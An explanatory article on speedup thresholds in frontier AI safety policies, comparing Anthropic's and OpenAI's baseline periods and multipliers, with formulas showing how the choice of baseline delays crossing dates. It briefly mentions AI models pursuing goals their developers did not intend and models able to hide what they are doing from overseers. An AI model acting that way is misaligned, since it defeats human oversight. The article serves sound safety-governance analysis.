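# Choosing the baseline period for AI research speedup thresholds

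## What a speedup threshold is and why it needs a baseline

A speedup threshold is a trigger in an AI company's safety policy. The company reaches it when AI progress is a certain number of times faster than it was during an earlier period, called the baseline period. That number, such as two or five, is the multiplier, and the baseline rate of progress counts as 1x. Once the company reaches the threshold, it must strengthen its safeguards or defend its decisions more fully in public. Companies adopted these triggers because they expect AI systems to do a growing share of the work of building AI, and because safety work might not keep up. People who agree on how fast AI is improving today can still disagree about whether a company has crossed its threshold if they use different baselines.

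### Safety policies and their thresholds

A frontier safety policy sets out how a developer of the most capable AI models will test them for severe risks and what it will do about any it finds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Companies write these policies themselves and revise them often.

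Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, named in advance, at which existing protections would no longer be enough. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. A model that could do this needed stricter controls on its use and better protection against theft. If Anthropic could not put these in place promptly, it would use interim measures, and if those failed too, it would withdraw the model.

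Automated AI research is among the most common dangers in these policies, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, although a model that speeds up AI research harms nobody directly. When Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, it reasoned that rapid and unpredictable advances could outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that acceleration could make all the other threats develop very quickly. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls the problem "adaptation lag", in which developers struggle to test and install protections in time and governments learn late about capabilities that exist only inside a company.

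When AI progress speeds up, more of it happens while tests and safety preparations are under way. Under version 2.2, a fourfold gain in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) was one of the triggers for a full round of tests, which Anthropic aimed to finish in about a month. Anthropic estimated that computing power for frontier training grew 4.2-fold a year and that better algorithms contributed a further 2.8-fold, or nearly 12-fold together. At that pace a fourfold gain takes just under seven months, and at twice the pace it takes a little over three, while the tests still take about a month. The problem is worse for most safety practices, which Clymer and colleagues estimate need more than two years of preparation. At double speed, two years would bring as much progress as four years at the old rate.

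None of this shows that a large acceleration will happen. Clymer and colleagues distinguish automating research from accelerating progress, and allow that automation may never lead to acceleration. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes two obstacles, the limited computing power for experiments and the months that training runs take, though it finds plausible ways around both. Crossing a threshold also doesn't mean that disaster is near. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its July 2026 models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but still thought it plausible that those models had crossed what they called the "early warning threshold".

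### Measuring a rate of progress

A rate of progress has to be measured in some quantity, and one candidate is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency. A company that uses three times as much computing power as last year, with algorithms that are three times as efficient, has increased its effective compute ninefold. Software progress is the part that comes from better algorithms, data and training methods, here the second factor of three. The two factors are not entirely separate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts the rate of software progress among the field's big open problems. It also points out that some innovations depend on scale, so fast software progress may be hard to get without more computing power.

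Other measures are based on what models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. If a company's best model scores 140 one year and 150 the next, the company is gaining ten points a year. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take an hour.

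Once a quantity is chosen, the crossing date is the first date when its measured rate reaches the baseline rate times the multiplier. If the baseline rate is ten ECI points a year and the multiplier is two, the company crosses the threshold when it starts gaining twenty points a year.

Measuring a speedup in effective compute takes more care because effective compute grows by multiplication. Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years of baseline progress in a single year. If effective compute grows ninefold in a baseline year, a company moving at double speed achieves an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year. An 18-fold increase would be a speedup of only about 1.3, which is the ratio of the logarithms, log 18 / log 9. Time horizons also grow roughly by doubling, so "twice as fast" for them means that each doubling takes half as long.

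### What "twice as fast" leaves open

The phrase "AI progress is twice as fast" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies what they are measuring and which past and present periods they are comparing.

The choice of measure alone can change whether AI progress appears to have accelerated. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability from 2023 onward, it found strong evidence in three (the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks) but not in the fourth. A deeper problem with any index of test scores is that calling a twenty-point gain twice a ten-point gain assumes a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, which is impossible to establish from the scores alone.

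The length of the present window matters because progress comes in jumps, when new models are released. Suppose a new release adds eight points within two months. Measured over those two months, the company is gaining 48 points a year. If it releases nothing better for another four months, the rate over the full six months is 16 points a year. A short window catches a real acceleration early, but it also makes one good release look like a trend.

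The past period is the least noticeable of these choices and is easily left out when a finding is repeated. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported, after eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. All three choices were therefore explicit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) changed the comparison to "twice as quickly as it was a year ago". But a year before the report was November 2025, which is within the period METR counted as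 fast, so the news version, read literally, compares the fast period with itself.

### Researcher productivity, historical speedup and counterfactual speedup

Even with the measurements settled, "AI has doubled the speed of research" can mean three things. It can mean that each researcher gets twice as much done. It can mean that progress is twice as fast as it was in the past, which is a historical speedup. Or it can mean that progress is twice as fast as it would be today if AI contributed nothing to the research, which is a counterfactual speedup. According to its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) amended its policy because readers of version 3.0 could have taken a doubled rate of progress to mean doubled researcher productivity, when it meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole.

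Doubling what researchers produce does not double progress, because they also need computers to run their experiments on. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, works with a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that puts numbers on this:

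speedup in research = (speedup in labour)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With computing power held fixed, doubling the labour term multiplies the pace of research by 2^0.55, or about 1.5. To double the pace through labour alone, AI would have to make each researcher about 3.5 times as productive.

Kwa applies the rule to Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps them with nothing else. Under a standard economic model, their total output is then the square root of eight, or about 2.8, times the old level, which the rule of thumb converts to a research speedup of about 1.8. This estimate is fragile because AI-written code may be wordier than human code, or may include programs that nobody would have bothered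 to write by hand. A plausible correction for wordiness lowers the 2.8 to around 2. Kwa also notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. Still, the calculation shows how seemingly conflicting figures for code, staff output and overall progress can all be true of one company. In March 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in their own output, and in April the company described the effect of AI on its overall progress as "well short of" a doubling.

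Historical and counterfactual speedups differ because things other than AI assistance also change over time. Kwa gives a case in which computing power grows eightfold while AI raises researcher productivity 3.5 times. By the same rule, the extra computing power makes research about 2.5 times faster and AI makes it 2 times faster, so the historical speedup is about 5.1x but the counterfactual speedup is only 2x. The counterfactual speedup can also be the larger of the two. If good ideas become harder to find, progress without AI might have fallen to half its old pace, and AI might be just enough to restore it. The company would then have no historical speedup but a counterfactual speedup of 2x. Anthropic considered almost exactly this case when it revised its policy in July 2026, and decided that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not cross its threshold, however much slower progress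 would have been without AI.

METR's November figures allow a rough comparison of historical and counterfactual speedups at a real company. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, a figure that Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, rightly calls tentative. If that share applies to the whole of the estimated 1.9x historical speedup, AI added about 0.72 times the old rate and other factors added about 0.18. Without AI, the rate would have been about 1.18 times the old one, so the counterfactual speedup is about 1.9 / 1.18, or 1.6x. It would be somewhat higher if AI was already helping before October 2025.

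The two claims also need different evidence. Once the baseline period is fixed, anyone with the scores and release dates can compute a historical speedup, so outsiders can check it more easily than a counterfactual one. The result depends mostly on which years the baseline includes. A counterfactual speedup needs no baseline period, but nobody can observe the same company doing the same research without AI, so an estimate has to rely on a model like Kwa's or on the judgment of people inside the company.

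As a plausible hypothetical, suppose a company's best model gained 8 ECI points in 2021, 9 in 2022, 11 in 2023 and 20 in 2024, and now gains 24 a year. The company has promised new safeguards once progress reaches twice the baseline rate. If the baseline period is 2021–2024, the average is 12 points a year, so the current rate is exactly 2x and the safeguards are due. If the baseline is 2024 alone, the current rate is only 1.2x, and the company doesn't have to add them until it gains 40 points a year.

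## The baselines written into company policies

Anthropic compared AI progress with the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024, until it dropped those dates in April 2026. OpenAI compares it with progress in 2024 alone. The two companies also chose different measures and attached different consequences to their thresholds, so Anthropic's 2x and OpenAI's 5x can't be compared directly.

### Anthropic's 2018–2024 baseline

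Anthropic first set a baseline in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.0*, which took effect on October 15, 2024. Under that version, a model reached the threshold for AI research if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or if it could "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning growth in effective compute. The acceleration counted as dramatic if the effective training compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

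Anthropic estimated the average growth at roughly 35x a year. It multiplied the combined growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, nearly 12x, by an informal estimate of 3x for improvements made after the main training run. Two years of growth at that rate come to 1,225x (35 × 35), which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000x. The rounding barely lowers the threshold, since 1,000x growth in one year is 1.94 times the baseline pace (log 1,000 / log 35) rather than exactly 2.

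The definition was broader than it looks. It concerned the world's most capable model, so a competitor's leap could have met it even if Anthropic's own pace stayed the same. A projected increase counted as well as an observed one, so Anthropic did not have to wait for a year of faster progress to end. The threshold was about a model's ability to cause an acceleration, but the definition did not require that a model be the cause. Under a literal reading, a surge in spending on chips could have met it with no help from AI.

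Applying the threshold would have been hard. Anthropic called the measurement of effective compute an open research question and warned that it might replace the metric. It planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the main training run. It had no metric for later improvements, such as fine-tuning, and counted the months that had passed instead, even though those improvements made up a factor of three in the 35x. Anthropic could also rule out the threshold more simply, without comparing growth rates, by showing that a model could not yet handle a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

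Crossing the threshold mainly brought stricter security. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Version 2.0 required at least ASL-3 security, which protects a model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) from most thieves other than states. Anthropic expected to need protection against states too, especially after a dramatic acceleration. It also expected to need a written argument that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

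In version 2.1 (March 2025), Anthropic split the threshold in two. Automating an entry-level researcher became AI R&D-4, and dramatic acceleration became AI R&D-5, with the same baseline as before. Anthropic kept the baseline clause unchanged in version 2.2 (May 2025), where it required at least ASL-4 security for AI R&D-5. ASL-4 meant protection against theft by states, but Anthropic had not yet defined the standard in detail.

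Anthropic gave no reason in the clause for choosing these dates. It probably chose them so that the baseline ran up to the newest figures available, not to mark the moment when AI began to contribute to research. In a footnote, it cited an estimate of compute growth that covers about 2018 to May 2024, and it published version 2.0 five months after that period ended.

The shorthand "2018–2024" for Anthropic's baseline is misleading because the period ends early in 2024, so it covers about six years, not seven. It ends shortly before OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, in September 2024. In April 2025 OpenAI credited advances in reasoning with letting it release better models more often than ever.

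### How the fixed dates disappeared

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a model able to fit two years of "2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one year. The multiplier was still two and the years looked the same, but the clause had changed in several ways.

The policy no longer included effective compute or the 35x estimate, so it had no stated measure of "AI progress". Two people could read it correctly and still reach different answers if one tracked the ECI and the other tracked time horizons. It also dropped the word "early", so a reader could include all of 2024 in the baseline. If progress in that seventh year ran at twice the average pace of the other six, including it would raise the baseline by a seventh. A company would then have to reach about 2.3 times the six-year average to count as moving at double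 speed.

Anthropic also changed the test from how fast the world's best model was improving to what a model could do. This restored the link to AI as the cause, which the earlier definition had lost. It also made the judgment more speculative, because Anthropic had to estimate what a model would achieve if the company used it for research. Anthropic called the wording a "working operationalization" and suggested that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

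The consequences of reaching this threshold became less strict. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to meet a security standard, whereas version 3.0 separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic planned to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish a Risk Report that at least one outside expert would review. It recommended that every frontier developer go further and make a strong argument that neither outsiders, including states, nor the developer's own staff could use its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also show that the models themselves were unlikely to cause one. Anthropic would not commit to meeting this standard unilaterally. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest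 protections would set the pace.

The 2018–2024 baseline lasted 37 more days. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on April 2, replaced it with the rate of progress Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". The threshold required aggregate AI capabilities to be advancing, or about to advance, at twice that rate, with automated research plausibly a substantial part of the reason. A model could also cross the threshold without any acceleration if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In July, Anthropic kept this approach in version 3.4 and added a comparison with the fastest extended pace it had observed before AI contributed significantly.

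Anthropic described the April change in two different ways. On its website, it called the change a minor update that did not significantly alter the policy's substance, and presented the new wording as a clarification about researcher productivity without mentioning that it had removed the dates. In the policy's changelog, it acknowledged "some substantive changes to make it better reflect our underlying intent". The changelog is more accurate, because replacing an average over named years with an expected rate changes who can check the baseline. Outsiders can estimate how fast AI improved between 2018 and 2024, but they cannot look up what Anthropic would have expected.

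Under version 3.1, crossing the threshold can commit Anthropic to delaying development. If Anthropic crosses it with clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It makes a similar promise if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic has not matched them.

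### OpenAI's two uses of 2024

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) uses 2024 as a baseline twice. It has two levels of concern, High and Critical, for each kind of dangerous capability, including "AI Self-improvement", the ability of an AI system to accelerate AI research.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". This threshold has no multiplier and concerns researchers' output, which can rise much faster than the pace of progress. OpenAI must then have security controls that meet its High standard.

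Critical means that AI can improve itself through fully automated AI research. OpenAI gives two indicators, either of which is enough. The "leading indicator" is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The "lagging indicator" is a speedup threshold with a multiplier of five, met when AI causes a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

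OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks. For a fivefold speedup, OpenAI presumably assumed an original gap of about 20 weeks, but the actual gap depends on which dates one uses. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 that December, 14 weeks later, and a fifth of that is under three weeks. It fully released o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025, 19 weeks apart. The full-release dates fit the example, but most of those 19 weeks fall in 2025, outside the baseline year.

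OpenAI gives no reason for using 2024 in either clause. It was the most recent complete year when OpenAI wrote them, and the one its researchers would remember best. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021 to judge how much the model helps someone make a known biological weapon.

The two clauses were still in use in September 2026, though OpenAI had begun to revise the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. That document's highest tier for loss of control covers a model that outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects and can hide what it is doing. The tier has no multiplier or baseline period. OpenAI (2026) stated on the same day that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach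 to the most serious risks. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra had reached that threshold, and linked to the April 2025 update as the framework it was applying.

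### The dispute over OpenAI's Critical threshold

The LessWrong post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI would halt too late. Suppose progress jumps overnight from 1x to 5x the 2024 pace and stays there, and "several months" means six. By the time OpenAI has to stop, it has made 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, which the post rounds up to about three years. Six months of that progress would have happened anyway, but assuming an overnight jump also favours OpenAI. If the pace first climbed steadily from 1x to 5x over a year, the climb would add another three years' worth of progress.

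A speedup that never quite reaches 5x is a bigger problem. At a steady 4x, OpenAI would make four years of progress every year without meeting the lagging indicator. It would then have to rely on the leading indicator. The post objects to that one too, because a model that surpasses human research scientists is already very dangerous and OpenAI names no test for deciding when it has one.

The lagging indicator is also vague. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent, or give a number for "several months". At 5x, three months bring 15 months of progress and nine months bring 45, so the last omission alone makes a large difference. OpenAI's own example doesn't settle the baseline either, because there are two possible gaps between o1 and o3.

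The post's argument from measurement error is less convincing. It suggests that noise might hide a fivefold speedup, and cites Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly pretraining algorithms improve, which has a 95% confidence interval from a doubling every 4.5 months to a doubling every 14.3 months. The ends of that interval differ by a factor of about 3.2, so a fivefold change would be larger than the whole interval, while a twofold change could easily fit inside it. Six months of data would give a much noisier estimate than the longer record behind Epoch's figure, but noise is still a reason to prefer a large multiplier to a small one.

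According to the post, outside organisations tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. Independent testing matters even more for a threshold with a 2024 baseline, because outsiders can see when OpenAI released its models but not how quickly its unreleased ones improved. The post also objects to OpenAI being allowed to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to acknowledge this publicly, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk.

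OpenAI has a reasonable defence on timing. The High threshold is supposed to be reached first, and OpenAI explains that by then it needs to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that Critical will require. The leading indicator can also trigger a halt before any speedup appears in the record. Halting further development is costly, so it makes sense to ask for strong evidence first. Requiring several months at 5x prevents a single good release from stopping development.

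The weak point in this defence is the gap between the two levels. The only specific safeguard OpenAI lists for High self-improvement is better security. For High cybersecurity risk, it also requires protections against misaligned models before large-scale internal use. OpenAI could therefore run at 3x or 4x for a long time with no duty in this category beyond the security controls it already had. An intermediate threshold at 2x, with milder consequences than a halt, would close much of that gap.

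The halt may also be short, since it lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The framework contains the same instruction for Critical cybersecurity risk, and when OpenAI placed Astra at that level, it announced stronger safeguards for the model's release.

The post proposes instead that OpenAI should halt when an independent body finds that METR's time horizon has passed two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. This rule needs no baseline period because it sets a level of ability rather than a rate of progress. The drawback is that it would stop a company with very capable models even if its progress had not accelerated.

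### Baselines without dates

Google DeepMind has been less specific about the baseline period. Version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of significant acceleration. Version 3.1 compares progress only with "historical rates".

If a policy doesn't give dates for its baseline, the company can choose the window after seeing the results. The hypothetical company that now gains 24 ECI points a year could truthfully report a speedup of either 2x or 1.2x over historical rates. An analyst who has to pick a window might try 2020–2024, which leaves out the first two years of Anthropic's old baseline and includes all of 2024.

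### The clauses compared

The table covers Anthropic's clauses up to the removal of the fixed dates, and both of OpenAI's.

| Policy | What it measures | Multiplier | Baseline | What crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | Effective training compute of the world's most capable model | 2x | Average from early 2018 to early 2024, about 35x a year | At least ASL-3 security, probably higher; a written case on misalignment risk |
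| Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | Same | 2x | Same | At least ASL-4 security; a written case on misalignment risk |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | "AI progress", with no stated measure | 2x | 2018–2024 | Company plans for security, logging and alignment tests; a Risk Report with outside review; stricter recommendations for the industry |
| Anthropic 3.1 (April 2026) | Aggregate AI capabilities | 2x | Rate expected without significant AI contributions; no dates | Same plans and recommendations; delays to development in some competitive situations |
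| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Effect on researchers' work | None; equivalent to one engineer assistant per researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | Security controls that meet the High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator (April 2025) | Time taken by a generational model improvement | 5x, for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards |

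## How the baseline changes the crossing date

Choosing a baseline period with faster progress makes the crossing date later. How much later depends on how quickly progress is speeding up. If progress stops speeding up, the choice of baseline can determine whether a company ever crosses its threshold.

### The crossing-date formula

A company crosses its threshold when g(t), the rate of progress at time t, reaches M × b, where M is the multiplier and b is the baseline rate.

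Suppose the rate starts at g₀ and grows exponentially, which means that it doubles at regular intervals. If k is its growth rate per year, then g(t) = g₀ × e^(kt), and each doubling takes (ln 2) / k years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Setting g(t) equal to M × b and solving for t gives the crossing date:

t = ln(M × b / g₀) / k

In words, count the doublings that take the rate from its starting point to the threshold, and multiply by the time each doubling takes.

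Now replace a baseline rate b₁ with another one, b₂. Subtracting the first crossing date from the second cancels both M and g₀:

t₂ − t₁ = ln(b₂ / b₁) / k

A baseline that is twice as fast therefore delays the crossing by exactly one doubling time, whether the multiplier is two or five.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's best model gains 8 index points a year through 2023 and 14 points in 2024. At the start of 2025, the rate is 14 points a year and doubles every 18 months, so k is about 0.462.

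Anthropic's old baseline period, early 2018 to early 2024, gives a rate of 8 points a year, ignoring the first weeks of 2024. The period 2020–2024 has four years at 8 and one at 14, which average 9.2. The year 2024 alone gives 14. A 2x threshold on the oldest baseline is 16 points a year. Rising from 14 to 16 takes ln(16 / 14) / 0.462, or 0.29 years, so the company crosses the threshold in mid-April 2025. The same calculation gives the crossing dates for the other two baselines.

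| Baseline period | Baseline rate (points a year) | Rate needed for 2x | 2x crossing date | Rate needed for 5x | 5x crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 to early 2024 | 8 | 16 | April 2025 | 40 | April 2027 |
| 2020–2024 | 9.2 | 18.4 | August 2025 | 46 | July 2027 |
| 2024 | 14 | 28 | July 2026 | 70 | June 2028 |

For both multipliers, the 2024 baseline puts the crossing 1.2 years later than the oldest baseline does. The 2020–2024 baseline delays the crossing by less than four months, because it averages one fast year with four slow ones. Counting all of 2024 in the oldest baseline, as version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy allowed, raises that baseline from 8 to about 8.9 points a year and delays the crossing by two to three months.

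The delay is 1.2 years for both multipliers, but the company makes much more progress during the 5x delay. It gains about 26 points between the first and last 2x dates, almost two years' worth at the 2024 pace, and about 65 points between the first and last 5x dates, more than four and a half years' worth. If a threshold is meant to have safeguards ready before capabilities arrive, a dispute over the baseline matters more when the multiplier is high.

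The delay also depends on how fast the rate is growing. Switching from the oldest baseline to 2024 would delay the crossing by less than five months if the rate doubled every six months, but by 2.4 years if it doubled every three years. The baseline matters most when acceleration is slow, which is also when people are most likely to disagree about whether there is any acceleration.

The gap between the crossing dates for two baselines is the same at every multiplier only if growth is exponential. If the rate instead started at 14 points a year and rose by 7 points a year each year, the gap between the crossing dates for the oldest baseline and the 2024 baseline would be 1.7 years at 2x and 4.3 years at 5x. If the rate grew faster than exponentially, the gap would shrink as the multiplier rose. Existing data don't yet show which case applies. For the three capability measures where Epoch AI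 found acceleration, several differently shaped curves fit well enough that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

### If the rate levels off

Suppose the rate in the example levels off at 20 points a year in early October 2025. The company still crosses the 2x threshold in April 2025 on the oldest baseline and in August 2025 on the 2020–2024 baseline. On the 2024 baseline, it would need 28 points a year, which it never reaches. Its permanent speedup on the three baselines is 2.5x, 2.2x and 1.4x respectively, so it never reaches 5x on any of them.

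With a multiplier of two and a final rate of 20 points a year, the company eventually crosses the threshold on any baseline below 10 points a year and never crosses it on any baseline above that. Collecting more data would therefore never settle a dispute about whether the company owes the extra safeguards.

A levelling-off is plausible. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with posts up to November 2026), interprets the records of OpenAI and Anthropic as each showing a single jump to about twice the old slope, followed by a roughly steady pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it more reasonable to expect that better AI will keep speeding up researchers, so that the acceleration compounds.

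Cotra also describes an opposing effect. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, while the human workforce grows at roughly its old pace. On this account, unless computing power starts growing faster too, AI has to speed up researchers more and more just to hold progress at its new rate, such as 20 points a year. If AI's help stopped growing, the rate would gradually fall, and a company could cross a threshold and later drop below it.

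### Updating the baseline

A company can also move its threshold by keeping the same multiplier and choosing a later baseline period. OpenAI has an opportunity to do this because, Constantin reported, it is rewriting the framework that contains its 5x threshold. In the example, the average rate over 2025 is 17.8 points a year. Changing the baseline from 2024 to 2025 would raise the 5x threshold from 70 to 89 points a year and delay the crossing by about six months. Changing it from 2025 to 2026 would delay the crossing by another full year, because the 2026 average includes one more year of growth.

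The extreme case is a rolling baseline, which moves forward with time, such as the average rate over the previous two years. If the rate grows exponentially, the rolling average grows at the same pace, so the ratio between them stays constant. With a doubling time of 18 months, the ratio stays at about 1.5, and the company never crosses a 2x threshold even as its rate rises from 14 points a year to 140 and beyond. It would cross only if the rate doubled in less than about ten and a half months. If the rate levelled off, the ratio would fall to 1x within two years, so the measure would show no speedup even though the company had not slowed down.

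A rolling baseline can still be useful for detecting a recent change in pace. But it is a poor trigger for safeguards that depend on the absolute speed of progress, because any speed that lasts long enough becomes the new baseline.

### Converting one threshold into another

Two thresholds are equivalent if they require the same rate of progress. To restate a multiplier M₁ on baseline b₁ as a multiplier on baseline b₂, multiply it by the ratio of the baselines:

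M₂ = M₁ × b₁ / b₂

In the example, 5x on the 2024 baseline is 70 points a year, which is 8.75x on the oldest baseline (5 × 14 / 8). A speedup of 2x on the oldest baseline is only 1.14x on the 2024 baseline. The company was already at 1.75x on the oldest baseline during 2024, before the steady acceleration began, so it needed only a small further speedup to reach 2x.

The conversion also separates the effect of the baseline from the effect of the multiplier. The company reaches 2x on the oldest baseline about 3.2 years before it reaches 5x on the 2024 baseline. Raising the multiplier from two to five accounts for 2.0 of those years, and changing the baseline accounts for the other 1.2. Comparing these two thresholds by their multipliers alone would miss more than a third of the difference.

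Converting between two thresholds works only if they use the same measure and someone knows the ratio between their baselines. A company can spare readers this conversion by publishing the required rate as well as the multiplier, as Anthropic did until version 3.0.

### Choosing units in which steady progress looks steady

The formula assumes a measure that rises by the same amount each year when progress is steady. Index points are meant to work that way, but effective compute and time horizons do so only on a logarithmic scale.

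Suppose a company's time horizon doubles every year, from one hour to two, then four, then eight. The company isn't accelerating, since the rate stays at one doubling a year. But if we measure progress in hours, the yearly gains are one, two and four, so the company appears to be moving twice as fast after one year and five times as fast after a little over two. Any quantity that grows exponentially would eventually cross any speedup threshold measured this way. To avoid this, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting its trends.

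Averaging raw growth multiples also overstates the baseline. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold in each of four years and a hundredfold in the fifth. In powers of ten, the yearly rates are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. Their average is 1.2, or about 16-fold growth a year, and twice that pace is about 250-fold. Averaging the multiples directly gives 28-fold growth a year, and twice that pace is 784-fold. This mistake would turn a 2x threshold into one of about 2.4x. The fastest year influences the error most, so the error is largest when the baseline period includes one exceptional year.

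Even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in time horizon can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated METR's time horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

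If a company's models passed through the easy stretch during the baseline period, the logarithm of the time horizon would overstate how fast they were improving, making the baseline too high and the crossing date too late. For example, a company whose models' time horizon grew from 3 minutes to 30 in the baseline year and from 30 minutes to 5 hours this year would show no speedup, even though this year's advance was harder.

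### Delays in measuring the present rate

All the dates so far assume that the company knows its rate at every moment. In practice it has to average over some recent window, and if progress is accelerating, the average is out of date. In the example, the average over the past year is only about 80 percent of the current rate, because the earlier months were slower. For a window of W years, the average is:

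g(t) × (1 − e^(−kW)) / (kW)

A rate measured over a trailing window reaches a given level a little less than half a window after the true rate does. A one-year window therefore delays the crossing by nearly six months in the example. On the 2024 baseline, the 2x date moves from July to late December 2026 and the 5x date from June to December 2028. A three-month window would delay the crossing by only about six weeks, but a single release could distort the measured rate more easily. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires at least three model generations for the "extended progress" in its baseline but sets no window for the present rate, so it does not specify how long this delay would be.

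Even with a one-year window, a one-off jump can temporarily push the average past the threshold. Suppose the rate stays at 14 points a year, and then one release adds an extra 10 points. The yearly average rises to 24, enough for 2x on both of the slower baselines, and falls back to 14 when the release leaves the window a year later. Distinguishing a one-off jump from a faster trend matters in practice because Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both.

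Requiring the speedup to last, as OpenAI does, adds more delay. If OpenAI's "several months" means six, the company in the example would meet the condition in December 2028 if it could measure its rate instantly. With a one-year average, it would meet the condition in June 2029, a year after it actually reached 5x. The rate also keeps rising during the wait. In the first six months after reaching 5x, the company gains about 39 points, or 2.8 years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. That is somewhat more than it would gain at a constant 5x. The LessWrong critique of OpenAI's threshold assumes a constant 5x, though its author expected the rate to rise quickly to 10x or 20x.

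Some delay remains no matter how the company averages its data. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the research behind a model has already happened by the time the model's scores show faster progress. In a November 2026 stock-market filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. Outside review also takes time. Nearly four months after July 15, METR published its view that Anthropic's models of that date had plausibly crossed the threshold.

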